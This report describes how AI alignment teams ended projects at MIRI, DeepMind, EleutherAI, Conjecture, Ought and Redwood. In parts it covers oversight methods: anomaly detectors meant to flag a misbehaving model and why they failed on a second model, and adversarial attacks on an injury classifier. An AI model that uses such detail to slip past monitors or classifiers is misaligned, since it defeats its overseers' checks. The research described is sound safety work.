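MIRI published its first research agenda, Agent Foundations, in 2014. Its researchers studied mathematically how an idealised reasoner should think when it is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself. One result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

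Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that the aim of work like logical induction was "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. AI engineers had no use for logical induction, and he wrote that it wasn't meant for them. As an example of deconfusion, he was confused at ten about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, but by twenty he had learned concepts that resolved this and that the best mathematicians of 1700 lacked. He thought that people's ideas about "aiming" an AI at a goal were still confused in this way, and that nobody could safely build a very powerful system until those ideas improved.

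In early 2017, MIRI's senior staff concluded that AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought, partly because AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had beaten the best professionals without any great conceptual advance. They still put a medium-to-high probability on AGI not arriving by 2035, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). MIRI decided to explore some very preliminary new directions in private, and to reassess in the autumn how much work to put into them. By the end of the year, these directions had become a large part of its research. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) described them as better suited to experiments in code than the older agenda.

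Soares disclosed three themes of the research. The most ambitious was finding a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a network's numbers to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the resulting network in detail, and Soares feared that it might pursue something other than what its developers had trained it for. Evolution was a precedent, since it selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented birth control. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but that people could understand and direct from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use.

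A second theme was finding parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. The last was running experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had tried on a computer before. MIRI's staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely linked to mathematical logic. Soares gave no technical details.

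He was optimistic partly because good engineers could contribute to the new work, whereas MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. Ideas from separate projects were also starting to connect, and he had stumbled on a solution to an old Agent Foundations problem while working on something else. He wrote that none of the researchers expected the work "to die soon". He admitted that the case for their progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations.

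### Why MIRI kept the work secret

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results stayed inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that publishing could hasten the systems MIRI was worried about, and Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which insights would do so. If MIRI's insights were like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and makes a computation more trustworthy but not faster, he thought MIRI should publish them as widely as possible. But they might be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a picture but was central to the discovery of machine learning.

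Soares and others noticed that this uncertainty also made them flinch from ideas whose dangers they hadn't thought through, and researchers said they could think more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that they would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism became easy to pass on only after James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

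Soares expected secrecy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get feedback and show donors that the work deserved their money. He still predicted that it would speed up the research overall.

Abram Demski, who worked on Agent Foundations at MIRI, came to disagree with the prediction that secrecy would speed up research. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research and that he thought this slowed it down significantly. It had also never been clear to him what would happen if MIRI found something good enough. His experience counts against the predicted speed-up, but it doesn't show how much secrecy hurt the 2017 directions, because he published a good deal of his own work. Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the 2017 work.

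### From steady progress to "largely failed"

MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), published that May, called 2018 a great year in which research had "continued apace". The first sign of disappointment came in December, in MIRI's fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2019). Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week than the week before. For example, he had realised that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. But he was disappointed at how much time he had spent improving his frameworks, and had expected more exciting results by then. He predicted that those results would come "reasonably soon".

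MIRI was still expanding at this point. It had hired eight researchers in two years, and a ninth was about to bring the research team to 20. It planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021. It asked donors for $1 million and expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, up from $6 million.

A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep focusing their main efforts on it. MIRI did not report that the project had failed any particular test. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said more mildly that the project had made less concrete progress than expected.

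The exciting results that Soares had predicted had evidently not arrived. That alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal, since he had also said that this kind of research can go years between sizeable results. The way the team worked in 2020 may be part of the explanation. Many of the researchers spent the pandemic living and working together in rural areas. MIRI said this had shortened feedback cycles and led to more experiments on the questions that decisions depended on, and so to more changes of direction. It called scaling back the 2017 research the biggest of these changes. So there may have been decisive experiments, but MIRI didn't describe any.

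Soares's earlier evidence of progress was also weaker than it must have felt. It is encouraging when a framework becomes simpler and explains more, but that could continue for years without leading to a new way of building AI. The DeepMind team had a similar difficulty with its reconstruction scores, which improved without showing that sparse autoencoders were becoming more useful.

### Why Soares did not wait to find the cause

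Soares could not choose between three explanations for the failure, and each suggests a different response. If MIRI had executed the work badly, it could try again with better methods. If the subject was very hard, more time might have been enough. If the underlying theory was flawed, that would be a reason to abandon the approach. A team would normally want to know which was true before giving up.

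Soares thought a sound theory would be of little use if it came after AGI, for example if the theory took 30 years to develop and AGI arrived in 15. (These numbers are illustrative, since he gave none.) He would therefore have had reason to stop even if the theory was right, so the decision tells other researchers little about whether one could build an alternative to gradient descent.

A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, most of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It held no fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors. MIRI did not say how many of the staff on the 2017 directions left, turned to other experiments, or stayed to try to rescue the work.

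MIRI's leaders considered hosting a range of approaches, committing to an entirely new one after a period of exploration, or carrying over ideas from the 2017 research in another form. MIRI's spending fell by about 30%, from a high of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022, although the 2020 figure included the cost of relocating staff during the pandemic.

### What the 2020 decision left alone

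In December 2020, MIRI announced that it was cutting back the research directions it began in 2017. It did not give up Agent Foundations, its mathematical work on agency, which had run in parallel. Some readers thought the announcement meant the end of that work as well. The confusion is understandable, because both lines of research aimed at deconfusion and Soares had called the new work "quite contiguous" with the old. MIRI's end-of-year update, MIRI (2024), also described the change loosely, as the point when the organisation began to scale back its "alignment research program".

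| | Agent Foundations | 2017 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Mathematics | Theory combined with software experiments |
| Publication | Some results public | Almost nothing public |
| After December 2020 | Continued | A few people tried to rescue the work |
| Later | The team left MIRI in June 2024 | Small-scale support in 2021 and 2022 |

The announcement included new mathematical work. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. In infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel modelled a reasoner whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one, whereas standard theories of learning usually assume that it does.

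### The move to policy in 2024

MIRI made a larger change in 2023, when it began moving towards governance and public communication. In 2024 it announced that these were now its main work. By then, it thought alignment research everywhere had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It expected an extinction-level catastrophe unless governments agreed to suspend frontier AI research.

Failed research can't by itself explain MIRI's later turn to governments. In 2018 Soares argued that MIRI should leave outreach to others, since most people motivated by AGI safety were already doing it in some form and MIRI was better at research. After the 2017 directions failed, MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better research plans and explaining to others why it thought the situation was so bad, rather than turning to governments.

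By 2023, MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would, and leading AI scientists had begun to issue such warnings themselves.

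MIRI's research results still mattered, because it would have had less reason to look elsewhere if its own work had been going well. The two-year search for a better plan had not produced one. Another project may also have failed in this period. In the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser post (MIRI, 2025), an employee described a "research push of 2020/2021" as the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. Those dates fit the 2017 directions poorly, so the employee may have meant a later project or misremembered.

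By 2023, MIRI had moved from an open-ended search for an alternative to this research to a definite plan, an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than anything else it knew of. One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than appeals to the public.

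The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI again cited timing, saying that rapid progress in AI had made Soares and Yudkowsky more pessimistic about such work yielding significant results soon enough. MIRI praised the team's work, and Demski says that people there advised him to continue it.

MIRI's leaders seem to have stopped supporting Agent Foundations because they doubted the approach itself, as well as whether there was enough time for it. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that a halt to AI development would give researchers more time, so an organisation campaigning for one had reason to keep funding them. A MIRI staff member replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it good that the work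 existed.

In 2026, MIRI mainly campaigns for a global halt to frontier AI development. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), it has published an article in *The Hill* urging the United States to lead such a halt, and started AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. By November it was also running an advertising campaign about extinction risk (rcc, *rcc's Shortform*, 2026). It still does research, much of it on how governments could bring about and enforce a halt. In November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of AI research.

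## Which smaller projects did alignment teams stop, and why?

Alignment teams have also ended much smaller projects, and not always because the method had failed. In early 2025, an alignment team at Google DeepMind, separate from its interpretability team, reported that it had ended a project on steering vectors. The vectors worked about as well as before, but ordinary prompting had become more effective.

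### A steering vector that stopped beating the prompt

A steering vector is a list of numbers the same length as the activation at one layer of a language model. Researchers add it to that layer's activations while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. This pushes the model's behaviour in some direction, such as towards more truthful answers.

The simplest way to find such a vector is to collect pairs of good and bad answers, average the model's activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. This had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it did not carry over to Gemini 1.5, so the team trained its vectors with a method called BiDPO. Each training question comes with a right and a wrong answer, and the following quantity measures how far a vector *v* shifts the model towards the right one:

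*m*(*v*) = [log *p*ᵥ(right) − log *p*₀(right)] − [log *p*ᵥ(wrong) − log *p*₀(wrong)]

Here *p*₀ is the probability of an answer without steering, and *p*ᵥ is its probability when researchers add *v*. Leaving out a scaling constant, training adjusts *v* to make this loss small:

−log σ(*d* × *m*(*d* × *v*))

In this formula, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and *d* is randomly +1 or −1. When *d* is +1, the loss falls as adding *v* shifts the model toward the right answer, and when *d* is −1, it falls as subtracting *v* shifts the model toward the wrong one. This lets one vector turn a trait up or down. The team later found that a simpler loss without this two-way feature worked about as well.

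The researchers hoped a more truthful model would give better feedback for training later models. They also hoped vectors would take little compute and time to make, so a company could respond quickly to a new jailbreak. On a model with 50 layers, LoRA's extra weights contain about 12,800 times as many numbers as a single vector.

The team trained on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Partway through the project, Google moved from the first version of Gemini 1.5 to the second. The table shows scores for the smaller model, Flash. Scores marked "about" are the unsteered score plus the team's reported gain.

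| | Gemini 1.5 Flash, first version | Gemini 1.5 Flash, second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 example questions in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |

The vector did slightly better on the newer model than on the older one, but the prompt with examples improved much more, raising the score by about 4 points on the older model and 20 on the newer one. The team had also been excited that training on a single question could raise the score by more than 10 points. On the newer model, this no longer gave a significant gain. Another group inside the company had strongly preferred steered models to ones with written instructions, but reversed its preference after the upgrade.

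In hindsight, the team thought the first version of the model had been unusually poor at learning from examples in its prompt, and that noticing this sooner would have saved a lot of time. Much of the method's early lead over prompting therefore came from that weakness. The method never had a clear lead over LoRA, because combining the method with LoRA beat LoRA alone by only 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.7.

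A vector trained on TruthfulQA seemed to raise the model's score on part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up answers, from 25% to 56%, but someone had reversed the correct answers in the data. With the right labels, the vectors left the score unchanged at best. After reading both datasets, the researchers judged their multiple-choice versions poor and suspected that the vector might only have taught the model to spot superficial patterns in TruthfulQA. The validation set had 256 questions, so the team could not reliably detect gains much below 10 points.

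Because of these faults, the result is weaker evidence about steering in general than about this project. The team learned that its vectors were not worth using in place of prompts, but it could not say whether they had made the model more truthful. It was still interested in conditional steering, which applies a vector only in certain situations. Its tests had suggested that this would be necessary, because a vector that helped slightly on TruthfulQA made the model worse at a general knowledge test when the model reasoned step by step. One of the researchers also credited Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who had been sceptical and had predicted the outcome better.

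Researchers elsewhere have continued to work on steering vectors. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that nobody knew how reliable the method was. In March 2026, Bao, Zhang and colleagues presented a new way to train vectors that work in both directions in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*.

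Another argument for steering holds even if it doesn't outperform prompting. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that telling a deceptive model to be honest might not be enough, whereas steering acts directly on the model's activations. The Gemini experiments couldn't test this because both versions were trying to follow their instructions. A fair test would need a model that resists its prompt.

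### Anomaly detection that failed on a second model

Results on a new model overturned the DeepMind team's conclusion. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, kept one model out of its experiments until the end so that it could test its own conclusion the same way.

EleutherAI was working on mechanistic anomaly detection, a problem that Paul Christiano had posed. The aim is to notice when a model is behaving abnormally without first explaining how it works. Researchers record the model's internal activity on examples they trust, then flag any new input for which that activity looks unusual.

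To test this, EleutherAI trained models to be "quirky". When a question was labelled with the name Alice, the model learned to answer as accurately as it could. When the label was Bob, it learned to apply an unreliable rule of thumb. The detector was trained only on easy questions labelled Alice, then had to pick out the ones labelled Bob from a mix of hard questions with either label. In December 2023, EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could succeed just by responding to the absence of the word "Alice", which would be useless against real misbehaviour. The group therefore made the task harder by using 16 names for each character and testing the detectors on names that were not in their training data.

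The most successful of the simple detectors measures how far an activation *x* lies from the trusted ones:

*D*(*x*)² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average trusted activation and *Σ* describes how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. The formula gives more weight to a departure from *μ* in directions where the trusted activations vary little.

EleutherAI tried a new kind of detector, based on what the model does with its activations. Its researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much the answer would change if they altered each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. On Mistral 7B, a small open model, the best of these detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.85, compared with 0.87 for the distance formula on plain activations. When the detectors could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test questions,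 the new approach reached 0.86 and the distance formula 0.94. The new detectors did better on one dataset, but EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported that none of them consistently beat methods that look only at activations.

Still, the simpler approach looked promising, because one detector had scored 0.94 on Mistral. The group then tried the same detector on Llama 3.1 8B, the model it had kept aside, and the average score was 0.79 (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*). Llama's results on arithmetic were about as good as Mistral's, but its average scores on every other kind of question were below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

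Llama did not learn all the quirks properly, but that does not fully explain the detectors' poor results. On some datasets it never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, and Johnston and colleagues excluded those from their results. It did learn to do so for questions about city populations and the sentiment of a text, and the detectors still did poorly on both.

EleutherAI found a better explanation in how far apart the two kinds of activation were:

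*S* = ‖*μ*(Alice) − *μ*(Bob)‖² / (total variance of all the activations)

The detectors worked where *S* was high, and *S* was lower for Llama than for Mistral. But calculating *S* requires knowing which answers are Bob's, which is what the detector is supposed to find out. The researchers tried a substitute that they could calculate from the model's outputs without labels, but it was only weakly related to *S*. Someone using the method on a new model would therefore have had little way of telling in advance whether it would work.

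The group also ran its detectors on a sparse autoencoder's latents and on activations transformed by another kind of trained network. Neither did noticeably better than the distance formula on raw activations. Sparse autoencoders have failed to beat simple methods in other cases too, although this one was trained on the original Llama and not on the quirky versions.

EleutherAI then announced that it was "deprioritising work on MAD for the time being". It said that it might return to it if it came up with "a compelling and significantly novel approach", and didn't name a replacement project. Johnston and colleagues suggested that the detectors might be effective in low-stakes settings, but that high-stakes use would probably require better detectors and better ways of testing them.

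EleutherAI tested its detectors on only two models with simple, artificial quirks, which is a narrow basis for judging the whole idea. The results are enough to reject these particular detectors for high-stakes use, because a monitor meant to catch unforeseen behaviour has to work on models its designers haven't tried, and these clearly failed on one of the two. If EleutherAI had tested only Mistral, it would probably have reported a success with some exceptions.

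### A company's review of its first eight months

Conjecture, an AI company founded in March 2022 mainly to work on alignment, made much broader judgements that were not based on measurements. After eight months, it wrote that most of its efforts had not made meaningful progress on alignment (Conjecture, 2022).

Conjecture's interpretability team had studied why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and proposed looking at polytopes instead of neurons. In many networks, the space of possible activations divides into a huge number of regions, called polytopes, and the network behaves like a simple linear function within each one. The team found that the mixing of unrelated meanings was less severe for polytopes than for neurons. But nobody could say how to use this to understand a network better, and Conjecture called the practical value "negligible".

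Conjecture judged interpretability research by whether it let people do something new, a test close to the one Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted more than two years later. By the same standard, Conjecture was disappointed in its theoretical work on language models. The best-known result of that work, an essay called "Simulators", describes models such as GPT as simulators of the people and processes that produce text. The essay was popular, but experienced researchers who had already thought hard about the models did not find it helpful. Conjecture thought it had spent months on one main output when it could have done short research projects aimed at points of disagreement.

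The clearest example of a stopped project was Refine, a Conjecture programme in which five participants each tried to develop their own research agenda. Conjecture had hoped for agendas radically different from existing ones but did not get them. Most participants said the main benefit had been getting to know the field and the hard parts of the alignment problem. Conjecture said it would not run the programme again in the foreseeable future.

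Conjecture also narrowed its focus. It still believed that pursuing many approaches at once gave the best chance of success, but it had limited money, so it decided to concentrate on one agenda combining interpretability, theory and research tools. It replaced long, polished projects with quick experiments, and said that its interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six. That was a reason to continue with interpretability, and at the time the company did.

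It later moved away from this agenda towards cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow. The work it left behind included research on sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's team later invested in heavily.

It is hard to learn much about polytopes or simulators from this verdict, because Conjecture measured its work against solving alignment in a short time, and almost any research would look like a failure by that standard after eight months. Unlike at MIRI, money also played a part. Conjecture admitted that it had spent a few months making its research easier for funders to understand, which slowed it down. Refine is easier to assess because it had a stated aim and missed it, though five participants is a small sample.

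### Breaking an argument into pieces

The case of Ought (2020), a non-profit, is the most ambiguous, because it published a mediocre result and stopped the experiments without saying that the two were connected. It was studying factored cognition, or whether a group can do complex thinking when each member sees only a small part of the problem. If it can, people might be able to check the work of AI systems on tasks too big for any one person to judge. Debate between AI systems, for instance, would benefit if a judge could assess one step of an argument without following the rest.

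Ought tested the idea with people instead of AI systems. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Other participants, who had not read the review, each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step of its argument passed.

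Ought built 51 such arguments and collected 2,722 judgements on the 49 it could analyse fully. For each version, it then chose the rule for combining judgements that accepted the most true claims while keeping false claims below a fifth of all accepted claims.

| What the participants saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
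| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Breaking up the argument helped somewhat. Ought could accept 10 of the 24 true claims, compared with 2 of 25 when participants saw the claim alone, and it accepted only one false claim. The difference between the last two rows mattered most for the theory, since the hope was that splitting an argument further would make it easier to judge. Those rows differed by one correct answer, and Ought said its results did not show whether the two versions differed significantly.

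The percentages also overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought picked the rules after seeing the data. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes to the rule greatly affected the results, and Ought called the method "brittle". Under two other plausible rules, the most detailed version was right 59% and 55% of the time.

Some failures came from the nature of the task. In one case, one expert falsely claimed that a film was about high-school activists, supporting this with quotations that called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The review made clear that they were adults, but the evidence was scattered, and the second expert could only reply with short quotations. In January 2020, Ought proposed future experiments that would simplify each step, build larger arguments and let the second expert write explanations.

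Ought finished its experiments on factored evaluation at the end of 2019, before it published a list of improvements to them in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). A reader later commented that the results did not seem conclusive and that the promised experiments had not appeared, and asked whether this had been the last update. Nobody replied there. In a later post, Ought gave only a limited explanation, mentioning that it had wrapped up the experiments and had since built Elicit, a tool for people who make forecasts.

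Ought's decision to stop its experiments with human participants does not count as a deliberate cutback after negative results, because Ought never gave the results as its reason. It may have found participants too slow or expensive, or simply preferred to build a product. It also kept working on factored cognition, with language models replacing the participants who saw one step at a time. Elicit became an assistant for finding and questioning research papers, and Ought later published a library and tutorial for factored cognition with language models. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, a system might ask a model whether each paragraph mentions a placebo and then combine the answers.

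### Projects that better models overtake or revive

A change of model weakened the case for both the anomaly detectors and the steering vectors, but in different ways. EleutherAI's result lowered *p*(A), the chance that another year on the detectors would succeed. The DeepMind team's steering vectors still worked, but *v*(A), the value of success, fell because a better general model could now do the same job with a few hundred examples in its prompt. For Ought, better models had the opposite effect, since they gave factored cognition a cheap supply of workers and made it worth trying again. A project stopped because models weren't good enough, or because a model had made it unnecessary, may therefore deserve another look when models change, whereas a flaw in the method itself would remain.

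A researcher may also drop a project after changing their mind about the future. One safety researcher gave up part of a 2025 project on the main disagreements about AI risk while still confused about some of the questions. The researcher had come to expect a single dominant superintelligence, so questions about a world with many powerful AIs seemed moot. MIRI's leaders had also stopped for a reason that depended on a forecast, in their case about when AGI would arrive.

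A team can easily announce that it has stopped a small project, but it can just as easily omit the announcement or reduce it to a few words. EleutherAI had no large staff to reassign and no earlier promises to donors to explain, so it needed only four sentences at the end of a technical update. They gave the result, the decision and what would change that decision, so another group could decide whether to pick up the work. Ought used only a few words, and a reader of its post could learn only that the experiments had ended.

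## What triggered the decisions, and how were they announced?

The table covers seven cutbacks that teams have described themselves. The trigger is the disappointment that, based on the team's account, appears to have contributed most to the decision.

| Case | Immediate trigger | Supporting reasons | Published evidence | What the team kept | What might reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
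| Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders | Sparse probes did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar harmful prompts | Other groups' negative results, known defects, few clear successes | Methods and scores, in research notes | Autoencoders as a tool, including new public releases | Significant progress on the main defects, or an important and tractable idea |
| Redwood, injury classifier | Some injuries still got through | The necessary changes meant nearly starting over, and simpler tasks promised faster learning | A conference paper and follow-up experiments | Adversarial training, on simpler tasks | No condition stated |
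| Redwood, interpretability | Explanations captured much less of models' behaviour than expected | Most of the problems had easier solutions | Some papers and a testing method, but few of the discouraging experiments | A search for problems that require access to a model's internals | No condition stated |
| MIRI, 2017 directions | Slow progress | The expected arrival of AGI, the need to look for better plans | Almost none | Agent Foundations and a few rescue attempts | A successful rescue, perhaps by correcting mistakes in the approach |
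| Google DeepMind, steering vectors | Examples in the prompt worked better on a newer model | Flawed test data, no clear lead over LoRA | Scores on both models | An interest in steering only in certain situations | No condition stated |
| EleutherAI, anomaly detection | Detectors failed on a second model | New detectors did not consistently beat simpler ones | Scores on both models | Nothing specific | A compelling and very new approach |
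| Conjecture, Refine programme | No radically new research agendas | Participants mainly got to know the field | A written review | One agenda combining interpretability, theory and tools | No condition stated |

A simpler method did at least as well in three of these cases, and in two of them people could use it instead. After Google DeepMind stopped trying to improve sparse autoencoders, linear probes could still detect harmful requests, and after the steering project ended, users could put examples in the prompt. EleutherAI had no such fallback, because its simple detectors had also failed on the second model. Redwood also ended its classifier project without a reliable filter. Losing to a baseline is therefore a fairly comfortable reason to stop if the baseline works well enough. When a method misses its target or fails on a new model, the original problem remains, and the team has to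 decide whether to try another approach.

Redwood and Conjecture both missed targets they had set themselves. Redwood had aimed for a filter that never failed, and Conjecture for agendas unlike any existing ones. These targets were very high, so missing them is by itself little evidence of how well the work went.

MIRI is the only team in the table that gave a deadline as its reason, but time also mattered to Redwood, whose researchers stopped partly because they could learn faster on tasks that didn't need human labels. Redwood had seen how slow its own cycle of attack and retraining was, while MIRI was comparing its progress with a guess about when AGI would arrive.

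Teams didn't always have a better alternative either. The DeepMind interpretability team and Redwood named what they would do next, but MIRI could only say that it would look for something, and EleutherAI didn't name a new project. Three of the teams indicated what might lead them to return to the earlier work. None of their conditions included a number or a date, so someone would have to judge whether an approach was new enough or whether progress on a defect was significant.

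### Google DeepMind's research notes

Smith and colleagues announced their decision in a set of research notes on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. They didn't think the material suited a paper but thought others might benefit from a less formal version. The notes still contain two reminders to add a link or cross-reference, and a reader pointed out an error in a caption. This format let the team release ideas it had only partly tested, such as its penalty on latents that fire too often.

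The researchers put the decision in the opening summary and said how far they had changed their minds. They rejected the stronger conclusions that sparse autoencoders are useless and that nobody should work on them, and they labelled their view that the field had over-invested as speculation. A LessWrong moderator added the post to the site's curated list and praised its combination of negative results, an account of the larger shift that followed, and seemingly good calibration about how large that shift should be.

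Most of the argument was still about the probing experiment, which people debated on X. Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's auditing contest, copied the exchange into the LessWrong comments. Marks thought the experiment didn't test the main claims people had made for sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda replied that the experiment alone had not changed his mind so drastically, and pointed again to the wider evidence. He said it was "kinda awkward" to present his overall judgement together with research that was only one factor in it, and acknowledged that the research was also the more emotionally salient factor.

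The awkwardness arose partly because readers could examine some of the evidence more closely than the rest. The DeepMind team had detailed results of its own on harmful requests, but for its other reasons it mostly cited other people's papers and said it hoped to write more soon. Readers could check the probing experiment step by step, so it was the natural thing to argue about. One way to avoid this is to publish the overall judgement separately. The team did something like that nine months later, when it described its new approach to interpretability and looked back on its 2024 work.

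The exchange also revealed details missing from the announcement. Nanda said the team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. He would have been happy if sparse autoencoders had done slightly worse than linear probes, but the size of the gap bothered him. Arthur Conmy, another member of the team, said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly and had since done little mechanistic interpretability. Joint announcements usually hide such differences because everyone who signs has to accept the same wording.

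Marks had never expected sparse autoencoders to give a complete and accurate account of a model, but he conceded that people who had hoped for this probably did need to change their minds a good deal. He also thought researchers had chosen poor tasks for testing interpretability, and admitted that he had mostly said so in private documents and messages rather than publicly. Nanda asked for suggestions.

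### Redwood's correction

Redwood's May 2022 post about its classifier was optimistic. Redwood described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. It also said that a contractor using its rewriting tools could find a failure for about $8, compared with about $10,000 by labelling random story continuations.

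Readers soon raised doubts. One pointed out that the cost comparison was unfair because contractors deliberately looking for failures without the tools would also find them much faster than random sampling would. Redwood agreed and cited a direct comparison it had since run, which showed a far smaller advantage for the tools.

Another reader asked whether the project had worked at all. Adversarial training had only doubled the time an attacker needed, and the reader had hoped it would make attacks many orders of magnitude harder. A Redwood researcher regretted not saying more about this in the post, but thought the team had made real progress on defence. The researcher guessed that finding a clear failure in the final classifier without tools would take at least several hours. When Redwood measured this, contractors needed 44 minutes on average, although many of the failures they found were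 borderline.

Four months after the optimistic post, Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, published a correction under his forum name, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the original's tone had been "too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished.

Redwood also added a note to the top of the original post, with a link to the new one. In a second note, Redwood said it no longer fully stood by a section arguing that a reliable filter would be enough and that there was little need to train the story generator itself to avoid injuries. By September, Ziegler thought the project should have trained the generator.

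The correction was popular. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, praised it in the forum's later review of posts from 2022 because Redwood had not kept trying to present its research in a positive light. He thought Redwood had learned from the episode and had not made a similar error since. He was not completely independent, since Ziegler had thanked him for detailed feedback on the post. Another reader thought Redwood had overcorrected and was unfair to what it had achieved, because not finishing a task doesn't necessarily mean failing at it.

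Outside critics, writing in March 2023, quoted Redwood's admission that the project had fallen well short of its target, and used it to argue that Redwood had scaled up its work without enough advice from experienced researchers. But they credited Redwood for being willing to change direction, because they had seen other organisations, especially academic laboratories, stick with a single mediocre agenda.

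An organisation that expected this kind of treatment might prefer to say less. But saying less would not have protected Redwood, because its critics were also unhappy about how little it published. They would mainly have relied more on what people told them privately.

Redwood doesn't seem to have published a similar post when its later work on simpler tasks ended. The main public account from the time is a comment that the academic who had advised Redwood left under the March critique. He wrote that the team had stopped after several months because it had made less progress than it wanted. He thought it should have been able to make that decision after one or two months, and that it had lost some time because it didn't know the earlier research well, including a few weeks stuck on a version of a standard problem.

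Redwood's shift away from interpretability was even harder to follow from outside. In March 2023, the critics could say only that they understood it had happened, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt published their detailed account almost three years later.

### MIRI's verdict in an annual update

MIRI announced its decision in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), in which its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, quoted Nate Soares's verdict in full. The update also covers budgets, the pandemic, highlights of other research, and whether to leave Berkeley, but Bourgon mentioned the limited progress in his second paragraph. The summary that MIRI posted on LessWrong, *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, opens with Soares's statement that the work had "largely failed". In its newsletter, MIRI called the change its biggest update and explained it in two sentences.

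Soares's wording was unusually blunt for an organisation that relies on donations, and MIRI was clearer than Google DeepMind or Redwood about what would happen to its staff. But readers could learn almost nothing about MIRI's research. Redwood and MIRI each gave three untested explanations for what went wrong. Readers could compare Redwood's with examples such as the throat-slitting passage, but MIRI gave them no examples, so they couldn't tell whether the project deserved to be called a failure or what someone trying something similar should do differently.

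MIRI's fear of speeding up dangerous AI applies to failed ideas too, because an idea that fails as a foundation for safe AI could still help make AI more powerful. That is a stronger reason to withhold the ideas than to withhold every description of how they failed. MIRI might have been able to say, for example, whether its prototypes had worked but run too slowly, or whether no one had managed to build one. Even this might have revealed too much, but outsiders can't judge whether it would have.

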